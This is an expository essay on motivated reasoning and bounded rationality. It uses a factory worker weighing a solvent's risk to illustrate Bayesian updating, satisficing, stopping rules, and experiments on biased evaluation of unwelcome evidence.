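# Why people form beliefs that serve survival and family rather than track the facts

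## What it means to track the facts or to reason towards a wanted conclusion

Motivated reasoning is people's tendency to reach the conclusions they want. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) traces the observation to Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people who have settled on an opinion, either because it is the accepted one or because it pleases them, make everything else support it. Psychologists, economists, biologists and philosophers have since studied this tendency together with the fact that people have little time, memory and attention for finding out what is true, and must also stay alive, keep an income and look after their dependents.

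Suppose a worker with two children hears from a colleague that a solvent she handles at the plant may be harmful. She might gather the available evidence, ask the safety officer and a doctor about it, and weigh everything she learns, whether it suggests the solvent is safe or harmful. She might never look into it, because her shifts are long and the children need supper. She might look into it but accept a reassuring leaflet at a glance, search an alarming study line by line for mistakes, and conclude that the solvent is safe. Or she might stay in the job because her family needs the pay, then justify staying by saying that people exaggerate these dangers and that she likes the work.

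In all four cases, she could tell a visitor to the plant that the solvent is probably fine. The cases differ in how she came to say it, and so in how much anyone could learn about the solvent from hearing it.

We can't assume that people in her position usually fool themselves. Workers at four major chemical plants estimated their risk of an accident at the published accident rate, according to an article in the magazine Regulation (1991), though its author thought awareness of health risks was probably less adequate. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984) describes workers who accept jobs without fully understanding the risks, learn from experience, and quit if the experience is too bad for the wage. Workers can learn less from experience about a solvent that harms them slowly than about a machine that injures someone every few months.

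### Tracking the facts

A belief tracks the facts when it would have been different had the facts been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick used this idea to explain what knowledge requires beyond true belief. On his account, a person who knows a claim would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true (Oxford Bibliographies, *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*, 2020). Nozick called these conditions "variation" and "adherence", according to the Cambridge essay collection *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*.

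The worker who looks for mistakes only in the alarming study fails the variation test, because she would probably have called the solvent safe even if it were dangerous. If the solvent is in fact harmless, she is right by luck.

*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* applies a related test to a person's reasons, which must be ones they would not have had if the belief were false. If a foreman would call the solvent safe whatever the laboratory had found, his assurance does not give the worker such a reason, even if it is true.

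This standard is strict. Someone with a 99.99 per cent chance of losing a lottery can reasonably expect to lose, but would have the same grounds for expecting it if they held the winning ticket. A belief can therefore fail to track the facts even when the reasoning is sound and no wish influenced it. Showing that a wish did influence a belief takes further evidence.

### Goals and the extent of inquiry

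In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Kunda divided the motives that affect reasoning into accuracy goals, where a person aims to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and directional goals, where a person aims to reach a particular conclusion because they want it. Kunda counted reasoning under either goal as motivated. Most later authors, including Hutmacher and colleagues, use "motivated reasoning" only for reasoning in which a directional goal is strong and outweighs the accuracy goal. This narrower sense fits the worker with her leaflet.

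The two goals can coexist. A mother may badly want to know whether the solvent is dangerous and just as badly want the answer to be no. An accuracy goal also doesn't guarantee an accurate belief, because people can only apply the methods they have and trust. Kunda cites experiments by Tetlock and Boettger (1989) in which participants who expected to justify their judgments to others thought in more complex ways. As a result, irrelevant details about a person swayed their predictions more than they swayed other participants' predictions.

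How much a person examines is separate from what she hopes to find. Comprehensive inquiry means considering all the available evidence on a question. No one has the time or memory to meet that ideal fully, and even the most careful of the four workers only approaches it. Selective inquiry means examining only some questions or some of the evidence. It makes beliefs incomplete, but it need not favour any answer. The worker who never looks into the solvent, for example, keeps her earlier opinion, which may have been pessimistic.

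### Wishful thinking, self-deception, confirmation bias and lying

Motivated reasoning involves using evidence or arguments in some way. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) describes Don, an academic who hopes that a journal was wrong to reject his article. Don reads the referees' comments and decides that they misunderstood a complex point. A few weeks later, in a more impartial mood, he sees that they were right. Four other things are similar enough to motivated reasoning to be confused with it.

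Wishful thinking is believing something because one would like it to be true, with little reasoning and little contrary evidence to overcome. For example, a worker who knows nothing about the solvent might assume it is harmless because that is pleasant to believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) minimally defines self-deception as acquiring and keeping a false belief, because of a motive or emotion, despite evidence to the contrary. Under this definition, the person's behaviour may also suggest some awareness of the truth. In the entry's example, Allison believes that her daughter is not having learning difficulties, despite most of the evidence she has.

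Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for instances that fit a hypothesis and to recognise them more readily than those that do not. As Mele points out, it can operate when a person has no wish for the hypothesis to be true, and it can operate even when the person wants it to be false. A worker who dreads the solvent may count every headache as a sign of poisoning and overlook the days without one.

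A liar tries to make someone else believe something the liar thinks is false. If a plant manager reads and believes toxicology results showing that a solvent is harmful, then tells the staff it is harmless, the manager is lying to them but may have an accurate view of the solvent.

The border between motivated reasoning and self-deception is the least clear of these. Some philosophers model self-deception on lying, so that the self-deceiver intends to produce the false belief. They then have to explain how someone could be fooled by a trick she knows she is playing on herself. Mele avoids this problem by arguing that a desire can affect what a person notices and how she interprets it without her intending to mislead herself. On his account, Allison need never have believed that her daughter was struggling. If he is right, much ordinary self-deception is the result of motivated reasoning whose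 conclusion is false and goes against the person's own evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say that someone leans towards an answer, one needs some idea of where she would have ended up without leaning. The usual benchmark is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how evidence should change confidence in a claim. Its simplest version uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7/12 chance. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, one multiplies the two:

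posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the worker starts with even odds, or 1, that the solvent is safe. She then reads an alarming report of a kind that is twice as likely to appear if the solvent is dangerous as if it is safe. The likelihood ratio for "the solvent is safe" is therefore 1/2, and her new odds are 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3, so her confidence that the solvent is safe should fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

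The foreman who would reassure her whatever the facts were gives her evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1. Multiplying her prior odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so his reassurance should not change her belief.

A colleague who began with odds of 4 to 1 that the solvent is safe, perhaps after years of handling it without trouble, should lower them to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, after reading the same alarming report. She now thinks the solvent is probably safe and the first woman thinks it is probably dangerous, though neither has made a mistake. When two people disagree after seeing the same evidence, the disagreement doesn't by itself show that either of them wanted a particular answer.

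The rule also helps show the effect of selective inquiry. Suppose each report is either alarming or reassuring, a reassuring one is twice as likely if the solvent is safe, and the reports are independent given whether the solvent is safe. If the worker stops after one report because she is tired, her probability that the solvent is safe is equally likely to end at 2/3 or 1/3. Suppose instead that she stops if the first report is reassuring and reads a second only if the first is alarming. Half the time she stops at 2/3. In about 22 per cent of cases the second report cancels the first and she returns to 1/2, and in about 28 per cent both are alarming and she ends at 1/5. Her average probability is still exactly 1/2, so her arithmetic is unbiased, yet she finishes on the "safe" side nearly twice as often as on the "dangerous" side. Fatigue explains why she reads so little but not this imbalance,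 which arises because she stops when she gets the answer she wants.

### The explanation in four premises

The proposed explanation of why people's beliefs so often suit their lives is a series of claims, each of which could be false.

1. Thinking is costly.
2. Interests decide what gets thought about.
3. Beliefs have payoffs besides accuracy.
4. Those payoffs bend the conclusion as well as the choice of question.

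Premise 4 is the disputed one.

An experiment by McAllister, Mitchell and Beach (1979), which Kunda reviews, supports premise 1. Participants who were told that a task was very important, or that they would have to defend their judgments to their peers, chose more complex and time-consuming ways of deciding. People evidently think more when more depends on the decision. However, the experimenters had given participants a list of strategies with the accuracy of each, so the result does not show that people choose this way without that information. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's earlier account of satisficing, which means searching only until an option is good enough.

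For premise 2, Hutmacher and colleagues report that people generally favor information that agrees with their preferences, though the size of the effect varies considerably between studies. These studies are hard to interpret partly because people with a stake in the question may also seek out information that contradicts their view in order to rebut it. The worker might pay attention to the alarming study about the solvent for that reason.

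Premise 3 needs little defence. The belief that the solvent is safe can spare the worker anxiety and keep her on good terms with her workmates whether or not it is true. People do dispute whether such benefits influence what she concludes once she has seen the evidence.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, offers a model in which the consequences of accepting a belief influence whether a person holds it. The person first uses Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each hypothesis is, then selects the one whose acceptance has the best expected consequences, given those probabilities and the harm that each kind of error would do. Both steps are unconscious, and the person is aware only of the resulting belief. In this model, a worker could unconsciously estimate a 1/3 probability that a solvent is safe and still sincerely believe that it is safe. The consequences can also favour believing in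 a danger, if missing it would be disastrous. Rigoli finds the evidence that motivation influences belief compelling but describes the debate as far from settled.

The main reason for doubt, which Bacon's remark already contains, is that the accepted belief and the pleasing belief are usually the same. A worker who has told herself for years that the solvent is safe, and who needs it to be safe, will resist the alarming report, and either her prior odds or her wish would explain the resistance. Hutmacher and colleagues call this observational equivalence, meaning that two different causes predict the same data.

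To separate the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of already expecting it, researchers need people who expect one thing and hope for another. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, found them before the 2016 American presidential election, when many supporters of Donald Trump expected Hillary Clinton to win. They recruited 900 people online and analysed 811, about half of whom wanted one candidate and expected the other. Each participant estimated who would win, read a passage about polls that favoured either Trump or Clinton, assigned at random, and then estimated again. Participants shifted their estimates further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whatever they had expected beforehand.

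In the full sample, participants also moved further towards polls that contradicted their expectations, but many had started with so much confidence that they had almost no room to become more confident. Among the 370 with more moderate confidence, the median shift was about 3.1 points on a 100-point scale after welcome polls and 0.7 after unwelcome ones, while whether a poll matched their expectations made no clear difference. This is fairly good evidence that desire matters separately from expectation about the outcome, though the shifts are small. It doesn't show how desire had its effect. Participants may have trusted the unwelcome polls less, or they may have trusted both kinds equally but failed to follow the unwelcome ones.

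That difference matters for premise 4. Sommer (2023) proposes that updating may be rational, while motivation can affect how people search for and evaluate evidence. People cannot choose to believe that the Earth is flat, but they can choose to look for evidence that it is, or try to debunk the evidence that it is round. Kunda similarly held that people reach a wanted conclusion only if they can build a justification for it that seems reasonable. If Sommer is right, premise 4 holds in a limited form. The worker's need for her wage could change the likelihood ratio she assigns to the alarming report, and so change her conclusion, but once she had accepted a ratio, that need could not make her believe the solvent was safe in spite of it.

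## Limits of time, memory and attention

A worker has to find an alarming report, read it and remember what it said before she can give it any weight. This takes time and attention that she could spend on her children or on sleep. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his situation, has stable preferences, and can calculate which of his options is best. Simon wanted a theory of choice based on the information and computing power that people really have. Rationality within these limits is called bounded rationality, a phrase that first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International.

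### Satisficing and the cost of search

In Simon's account, a person who satisfices begins with an aspiration level, the line between a satisfactory result and an unsatisfactory one. Someone selling a house might set hers at $15,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. She does not have to list every possible buyer or estimate how much the best of them would pay. She raises the level if good offers come easily and lowers it if none comes.

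The economist George Stigler, in *The Economics of Information* (1961), treated search as something people buy. Suppose half the shops in a town charge $3 for an item and half charge $2. A buyer who asks at one shop pays $2.50 on average. If she asks at two and buys from the cheaper, she pays $2.25 on average, and if she asks at three, about $2.13. The second enquiry saves her 25 cents on average, the third 12.5 cents and a fourth about 6 cents. If each enquiry takes 10 cents' worth of her time and she has to decide in advance how many to make, she should make three. One time in eight she will find only the higher price, but a fourth enquiry would cost her more than it would save on average.

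Stigler's buyer has to know how prices vary before she can work out when to stop searching, and working that out also takes time. Simon's seller only needs to know her aspiration level, the lowest price she will accept. In both cases, a sensible person stops searching while there is still something to learn.

### A parent with one free hour

Applied to belief, Stigler's point implies that people should gather evidence until the expected gain from one more piece no longer outweighs the time and effort needed to get it. The gain comes from the chance that the evidence will lead to a better decision.

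Suppose the worker has one free hour after the children are asleep, enough to read three reports on the solvent at twenty minutes each. By morning she must decide whether to ask for a transfer. Before reading, she thinks the solvent is as likely to be safe as dangerous. Each report has a two-in-three chance of being right, independently of the others. Either mistake, leaving a safe job or staying in a dangerous one, would cost her $270. A serious illness would cost far more and justify more reading, but small numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

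| Reports read | Chance of a mistake | Expected cost of mistakes | Saving from the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | $135 | – |
| 1 | 1/3 | $90 | $45 |
| 2 | 1/3 | $90 | $0 |
| 3 | 7/27 | $70 | $20 |

The second report doesn't improve her choice by itself. If it agrees with the first, she does what she was already going to do. If it disagrees, she is back at even odds and neither choice is better. It helps only because a third report can then break the tie.

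If the twenty minutes it takes to read a report are worth $18 to her, she should read the first one, which saves $45. If she continued, she would read a second report and, in the four cases out of nine where the first two disagree, a third. That would cost $26 of her time on average and save another $20, so she should stop after one report and accept a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

If twenty minutes are worth only $9, reading on costs $13 on average and still saves $20, so she should continue even though the next report alone is worth nothing. The rule works only if the value of "one more piece" includes the value of the further evidence that piece would make useful.

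### Choosing how to think

The worker could also phone a friend who is a nurse, or do whatever most of her colleagues do. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, treat the way of thinking as itself a choice:

best way of thinking = the one with the highest (expected payoff of the result − expected cost of the thinking)

If twenty minutes of the worker's time is worth $18, reading one report costs her $108, of which $90 is expected mistakes and $18 is time. Reading up to three reports costs $114, and guessing costs $135. If a five-minute call to the nurse would leave her with a 37 per cent chance of a mistake, it would cost about $104, so she should make the call and read no reports.

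Lieder and Griffiths offer this calculation as a method for psychologists, and do not suppose that people do it in their heads. Psychologists describe the problem a person faces, list the ways of thinking open to her and the time and effort each takes, work out which is best, and compare the answer with what people do. They have applied the method to anchoring, the habit of starting an estimate from an initial number and adjusting it too little. In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. Participants adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, as expected if they were limiting their thinking to what was worth the effort.

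A psychologist who sets the penalties for using time, memory and attention after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so experiments that set them beforehand are the most convincing. The formula also doesn't specify what counts as a payoff. If the payoff is accuracy, the best way of thinking is a low-effort route to the truth. If the payoff includes comfort, or if the penalties include the unpleasantness of changing one's mind, as in some formal models, the best way of thinking may favour one answer.

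Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, gives two reasons besides saving time to use heuristics, rules of thumb that draw on only part of the evidence. First, nobody can have a duty to carry out reasoning that is beyond her. Second, a simple rule sometimes predicts better than a complex one, because a complex rule fitted to a few past cases picks up their chance features along with the real pattern. How well a heuristic works depends on where a person uses it. Copying one's colleagues works well in a plant where people talk openly about injuries, but badly in one where complaining gets people fired.

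### Which questions deserve an answer

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that to count as having beliefs at all, a person must draw some of the conclusions that follow from her beliefs and remove some of the contradictions among them, but need not draw or remove them all. To show why nobody could do so for all of them, he imagined a computer that checks each possible combination of true and false in the time light takes to cross a proton. In twenty billion years, it could test a set of only about 138 unrelated beliefs for consistency. Memory also limits reasoning. One of Cherniak's characters knows that flames ignite petrol, but lights a match to see whether his tank is empty because he fails to recall the danger when he needs to.

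Any belief also implies endless trivial ones. For example, if the solvent is in the blue drum, then it is in the blue drum or in Portugal. Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), advised people not to clutter their minds with such things. Jane Friedman, in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2018), argued that if this advice is good, excellent evidence for a claim does not settle whether one should believe it, because one's interests also matter. Tomat (2024), in *Cilji omejene epistemske racionalnosti*, similarly restricts rational inquiry to questions relevant to the person asking.

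Under Friedman's argument, the worker may have no opinion about how many blades of grass grow outside the plant. But the argument gives her no reason to prefer one answer to a question she has taken up. It also gives her no reason to avoid asking about the solvent, since few questions matter more to her. If she avoids the subject because she dreads what she might find, she cannot justify this as a way to avoid mental clutter.

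Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) gives a general account of how people with limited abilities should inquire. On this account, a step in an inquiry is rational if it is the best thing the person could do, given her evidence, and she does it for the reasons that make it best. Knowledge counts as a good, and so do rest and time with one's children. The Brains Blog post *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* adds that a person could have avoided some irrational beliefs only by inquiring irrationally. For example, a worker may hold two contradictory beliefs about ventilation, but discovering this might take a month of weekends that would be better spent resting or with her children.

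Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens an exchange between Thorstad and three critics. Alexandra Peláez agrees that looking into a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but argues that someone who does look into it can do so well or badly, depending on how she chooses sources and weighs counterevidence. Thorstad replies that an activity can have internal standards like these without their determining what anyone ought to do. In the case of the worker with her reassuring leaflet, a rule that counts every good, including relief from worry, might favour stopping there. Peláez can still call this bad inquiry, even if the worker has a better evening as a result.

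Under Thorstad's rule, only the best use of one's time is rational. Z Quanbeck thinks this demands too much, because it would make most of the inquiry people do irrational, including most reading of celebrity gossip. That would defeat Thorstad's aim of showing that many apparent errors come from sensible thinking. Thorstad answers that people can often find a good option when they cannot find the best one, and that rationality could come in degrees.

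Jeremy Shipley suggests that only evidence counts for or against a belief, but that practical stakes can affect how much evidence is enough. On this view, the worker's children give her a reason to want stronger evidence before she calls the solvent safe, but they are not evidence that it is safe. Thorstad considers Shipley's view compatible with the book. Whether practical reasons can justify a belief outright is a separate dispute.

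### Money worries and mental capacity

These accounts take a person's mental capacity as given, but poverty might reduce it. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) proposed that money worries occupy people's minds even when they are not making a financial decision. They asked 101 shoppers at a New Jersey mall how they would handle expenses such as a car repair, which cost $150 for some shoppers and $1,500 for others. With the problem still on their minds, the shoppers took two tests. In Raven's matrices, they chose the missing piece of a pattern. In the other test, they had to respond quickly and often resist their first impulse.

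Shoppers with below-median incomes did about as well as the rest when the repair was cheap, but much worse when it was expensive. The richer shoppers did equally well in both cases. The effects in this experiment and its repetitions were large, ranging from 0.88 to 0.94 standard deviations. The same numbers produced no such gap in problems unrelated to money, so a fear of big numbers does not explain it. Paying 25 cents for each correct answer did not close the gap either.

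The researchers also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, who are paid for their cane once a year. In the fortnight before the first test, 78 per cent of them had pawned belongings, compared with 4 per cent before the second test, after harvest. They solved an average of 4.35 out of 10 Raven's problems before harvest and 5.45 after it. Physical work is unlikely to explain the difference, because the result was similar among 316 farmers who had already cut their cane by the first test and were waiting for the money. Practice is also an unlikely cause, because another 100 farmers who first took the tests after harvest did about as well on Raven's as those retaking them. Mani and colleagues compared the effect of money worries to that of losing a night's sleep and estimated it at about 13 IQ points.

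Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Scholten soon reanalysed the mall experiments using shoppers' actual incomes instead of dividing them into rich and poor at the median, and could not confirm the result. They blamed tests so short and easy that many shoppers scored near the maximum. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores were also better after harvest in later studies in Zambia and Uganda, but not in Brazil. Szecsi and colleagues considered some of the Ugandan effects unrealistically large and left them out of their main analysis.

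Researchers can make a cleaner comparison around paydays by choosing at random whom to test before the money arrives. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned 3,821 Americans with household incomes below $40,000 to be surveyed before or after payday. The two groups did equally well on the cognitive tests. But participants knew when their money was coming, so the result may not apply to lasting poverty.

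Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Scarcity and cognitive function around payday*, replied that for someone paid every two weeks, a week before one payday is also a week after the last. They reanalysed the larger of the two samples and found lower scores among people who finished the survey within about four days of payday. But participants chose which day to answer, and people who put off a survey may differ from people who do it at once. Mani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the result changes with details such as whether one uses test scores or response times. The original comparison deserves more trust because it relied on random assignment.

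Szecsi and colleagues combined 26 results from 14 studies in which people's actual finances changed, excluding experiments with hypothetical bills. Having more money improved performance by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, or about one IQ point, with a plausible range from zero to 0.18. The Bayes factor was 1.35, meaning the data were only slightly more probable if money has an effect than if it has none. The results of the payday studies alone were more than five times as probable if there is no effect. The results of the cash-grant studies were about eight times more probable if there is a small benefit than if there is none, but only three of twelve alternative analyses of those studies supported a benefit.

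de Almeida, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, report a larger deficit of 0.43 standard deviations, which shrinks to 0.15 once they account for education. Their data include comparisons between poorer and richer people, who differ in much besides their current money worries.

The evidence no longer supports the claim that being short of money greatly reduces mental capacity, though it may reduce it slightly. Scarcity may have a larger effect on where people direct their attention. De Almeida and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and Tomm in which people on a small budget looked more at the prices on a menu and less at a notice about a discount that would have helped them. A parent counting the days to payday could similarly overlook a safety notice.

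The farmers and others who took these tests had no reason to hope for one answer over another, such as which shape completes a pattern. A lower score therefore shows less accurate thinking, not a bias towards what the person wants.

### Whether limits alone produce a lean

A stopping rule is indifferent if a person following it would stop at the same point even if every reassuring report were alarming and every alarming one reassuring. The parent with one free hour followed such a rule. Any series of reports that would lead her to call a dangerous solvent safe has a mirror image that would lead her to call a safe solvent dangerous. Because the reports are equally reliable in both directions, the first series is as probable when the solvent is dangerous as the second is when it is safe. She is therefore as likely to call a dangerous solvent safe as she is to call a safe one dangerous, however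 little she reads. Tiredness makes both mistakes more frequent, but neither becomes more likely than the other.

Her conclusions can still be biased for reasons other than what she wants to believe. If the company hands out reassuring leaflets and she has no time to look further, she may become too confident that the solvent is safe, whereas in a plant full of frightening rumours the same lack of time would leave her too worried. If she starts out nearly certain, she may decide that no single report could change her decision, and so read none and keep her old view. One mistake may also have worse consequences than the other. If a transfer would mean a large cut in pay, she has good reason to double-check an alarming report before acting on it, though an onlooker could easily take this for wishful thinking. Any of these biases can also lead her away from what she would like to believe.

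Now suppose she accepts a reassuring answer the way Simon's seller accepts a good offer. She has the same hour and three reports, and mistakes in either direction are still equally bad, but she stops reading as soon as reassuring reports outnumber alarming ones. Otherwise she reads all three and goes with the majority.

| How she reads | Calls a dangerous solvent safe | Calls a safe solvent dangerous | Average number of reports |
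|---|---|---|---|
| One report only | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| Up to three, stopping when two agree | 26% | 26% | 2.4 |
| Up to three, stopping once reassured | 41% | 19% | 2 |

The parent who stops once reassured reads twice as much as the parent who reads a single report and makes slightly fewer mistakes overall, about 30 per cent against 33, but her judgement is still biased towards reassurance. As in the earlier example with two reports, she can still calculate the odds correctly from what she has read. She would also become overconfident only if she forgot the alarming reports or found reasons to discount them.

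With more free evenings, an even-handed reader would make both mistakes less and less often, but a reader who stops only when reassured would call a dangerous solvent safe more often. Her error rate would rise from 41 per cent towards 50 per cent, because each further report is another chance to find the answer she wants.

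## Motivated reasoning and how to tell it from ordinary inference

A parent who keeps reading reports until one reassures her will lean towards "safe" even if she weighs each report correctly. Kunda proposed that a wish also affects how people use the evidence they already have. On this account, someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. She searches her memory for supporting facts and rules, and if she finds enough, she accepts the conclusion and thinks she has been objective. She doesn't notice that she used only part of what she knows, or that a different wish would have led her to use a different part.

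### How a wish affects reasoning

The search for evidence may begin with a question shaped by what a person hopes is true. A worker who hopes that the solvent is safe will probably ask herself whether it is safe, and confirmation bias will then favour memories that suggest it is. In a study by Sanitioso (1989), people asked whether they were extraverted remembered more extraverted things about themselves, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than people asked whether they were introverted.

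Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) gave participants a reason to prefer one answer by persuading some that extraversion is an advantage and others that introversion is. Those led to value introversion listed more memories of behaving in an introverted way, and were more likely to list one first. In another study, participants led to value introversion were also quicker to produce such memories and slower to produce extraverted ones. The speeds matter because participants who only wanted to make a good impression could choose which memories to report, but would find it harder to control how fast they came to mind. Similarly, the worker may think of the men who handled the solvent for thirty years and stayed well before she thinks of the one who left with a cough.

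A wish can also affect which rule of inference a person uses. Suppose that 15 per cent of a town's cabs are green, and that a witness who gets colours right 80 per cent of the time says the cab in a hit-and-run was green. The odds that it was green are 15/85 × 80/20, or about 0.7, a probability of 41 per cent. People usually ignore how rare green cabs are and rely on the witness alone. But when Ginossar and Trope (1987) asked participants to answer as if they were the green cab company's lawyer, they gave much lower estimates if green cabs were rare. They evidently knew the rule and used it when it helped them. Kunda points out that these participants may just have thought harder. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that people with the same goal ignore the rule when it would hurt their case.

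People also examine unwelcome evidence more critically. In experiments published in 1987, Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Heavy and light consumers among the men did not differ this way. If heavy consumers doubted the article only because of what they already believed about caffeine, the men who consumed a lot should have doubted it too.

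B. R. Sherman and Kunda (1989) repeated the finding with a better design, in which the article said that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy consumers were less persuaded by the first version, and light consumers were less persuaded by the second. Readers who had reason to dislike the conclusion listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods less sound. Separately, Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken reported in 1992 that women who drank coffee were less inclined than other women to believe in a link between caffeine and disease.

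Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) on how people handle an unwelcome medical result. Ditto and Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. For some, green would mean that they had the deficiency, and for others that they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants hoping for green waited longer before they accepted the result.

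In two earlier studies that similarly used a fictitious enzyme deficiency, participants who were told they had the deficiency rated it as less serious and the test as less accurate than participants who were told they did not. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this difference in standards as people asking whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one.

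### How far a belief can bend

In Kunda's theory, the need for a justification also limits what people can believe. Klein and Kunda (1989) told participants that they would play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent, and then showed him answering every question in a sample correctly. His future partners thought he was better at history than his future opponents did. But even his future opponents rated him above average, because they could hardly ignore a perfect score. They made the score less impressive by rating the average student as better at the game, and luck as more important, than his future partners did.

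The bias may disappear when people have almost no information to support the conclusion they want. Participants in an experiment by Berscheid and colleagues (1976) watched a taped discussion among three people and liked the one they expected to date more than the other two. Omoto and Borgida (1988) told White men little about a White woman beyond her preferences in things such as food and colours. Men who expected to date her liked her no more than men who expected only to meet her briefly.

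The changes that experimenters produce are often small. In a study by Dunning, Story and Tan (1989), students rated their own social skills more highly after a training session that praised social skills as the route to success in business, but the largest average change in the study was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. Kunda takes such small changes as indirect evidence that people consult what they already know about themselves. The small changes could also be a compromise between wanting a new opinion and wanting to keep the old one.

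Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, argues that supporters of a party will rarely explain away misconduct if the evidence is clear, the offence is severe and the party is plainly responsible. A British scandal provides a test outside the laboratory. A video about Partygate, the gatherings held in government offices during the Covid lockdowns, came out unexpectedly during a national survey. A recording is much harder for supporters to dismiss than a rumour, which they can blame on opponents. After the video came out, ratings of the government's performance fell even among the governing party's supporters.

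Kunda assumes that people want to be objective and so have to hide their bias from themselves. But when Jettinghoff (2025) asked people about this in *Believe What You Will*, many said that social, emotional and especially moral goals may properly guide beliefs about facts. Those who approved of social and emotional bias made self-serving judgments, while those who disapproved showed no sign of doing so. Even people who said that only evidence should count were more willing to treat anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral reason to want the conclusion. If the worker thinks a good mother ought to stay hopeful, she may need less justification for her belief than Kunda supposed.

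### What wanting to be right does

Kunda also reviewed experiments in which participants wanted to be accurate and had no reason to prefer any answer. The experimenters told them, for example, that they would have to justify their judgements to others or that the judgements would affect someone's life. These participants relied less on their first impressions of a person and less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays. They also anchored less on an initial number when estimating probabilities.

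Tetlock (1985) tested whether people who expect to justify their answers think harder or merely hedge. Participants explained why a person had behaved in a certain way. Those who expected to justify their answers were less inclined than others to blame the person's character when the person had had little choice, but not when the person had had plenty. If they had merely been hedging, they would have toned down their judgements in both cases.

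The warning has to come before the evidence. Tetlock found that it had no effect if participants heard it after seeing the evidence but before giving their judgement. Expecting to answer questions apparently affects how people take in evidence. If the worker's husband wants her to think carefully about the solvent, he should tell her before she opens the leaflet that he will ask for her reasons.

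Extra thought does not always improve judgment. Tetlock and Boettger's participants gave extra weight to irrelevant details, an example of the dilution effect, in which such details weaken the influence of relevant ones. Someone might predict high marks for a student who studies thirty hours a week, then lower the prediction on learning that he plays tennis. A person who expects to defend her answer tries harder to use every detail, including the irrelevant ones.

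People who want to be accurate also need to know a better way to judge evidence. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that participants who were told to be objective still judged unwelcome research more harshly. Participants did not do this when asked how they would have judged the same study with the opposite results. We would expect this if people look for evidence that fits their question without realising that they are leaving anything out.

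These experiments do not show what happens when a person wants to be right and also wants a particular answer. Kunda suspected that the desire to be right could make the bias worse, because a longer search turns up more support for the preferred answer, but nobody had tested this properly by 1990. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand examined a related question in politics, whether people who are good at reasoning are better at defending what they want to believe. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong, and compared participants' beliefs after new information with those of an unbiased person using Bayes' rule. Participants who thought more analytically ended up closer to the unbiased answer, and the study found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias.

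### Unequal scrutiny without a wish

In the 1970s, psychologists objected that prior beliefs could explain the results of every experiment then offered as proof of motivated reasoning just as well as wishes could, a problem called observational equivalence. For instance, smokers found the Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than nonsmokers did. But they may have already thought smoking was fairly safe, which may be why they smoked.

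The enzyme experiments are open to the same objection. Students tend to assume they are healthier than average. Suppose a student thinks she has a 1 in 20 chance of a deficiency and that the test is right nine times out of ten. After a bad result, the odds that she has the deficiency are 1/19 × 9 = 9/19, a probability of about 32 per cent. The result is probably wrong, so she should want another test. After a good result, the odds that she is healthy are 19 × 9, or 171 to 1, so she has little reason to check. She would treat the two results differently even if she did not care which she got. She would also wait longer for a strip to turn green if green meant healthy, because she expects it to turn green.

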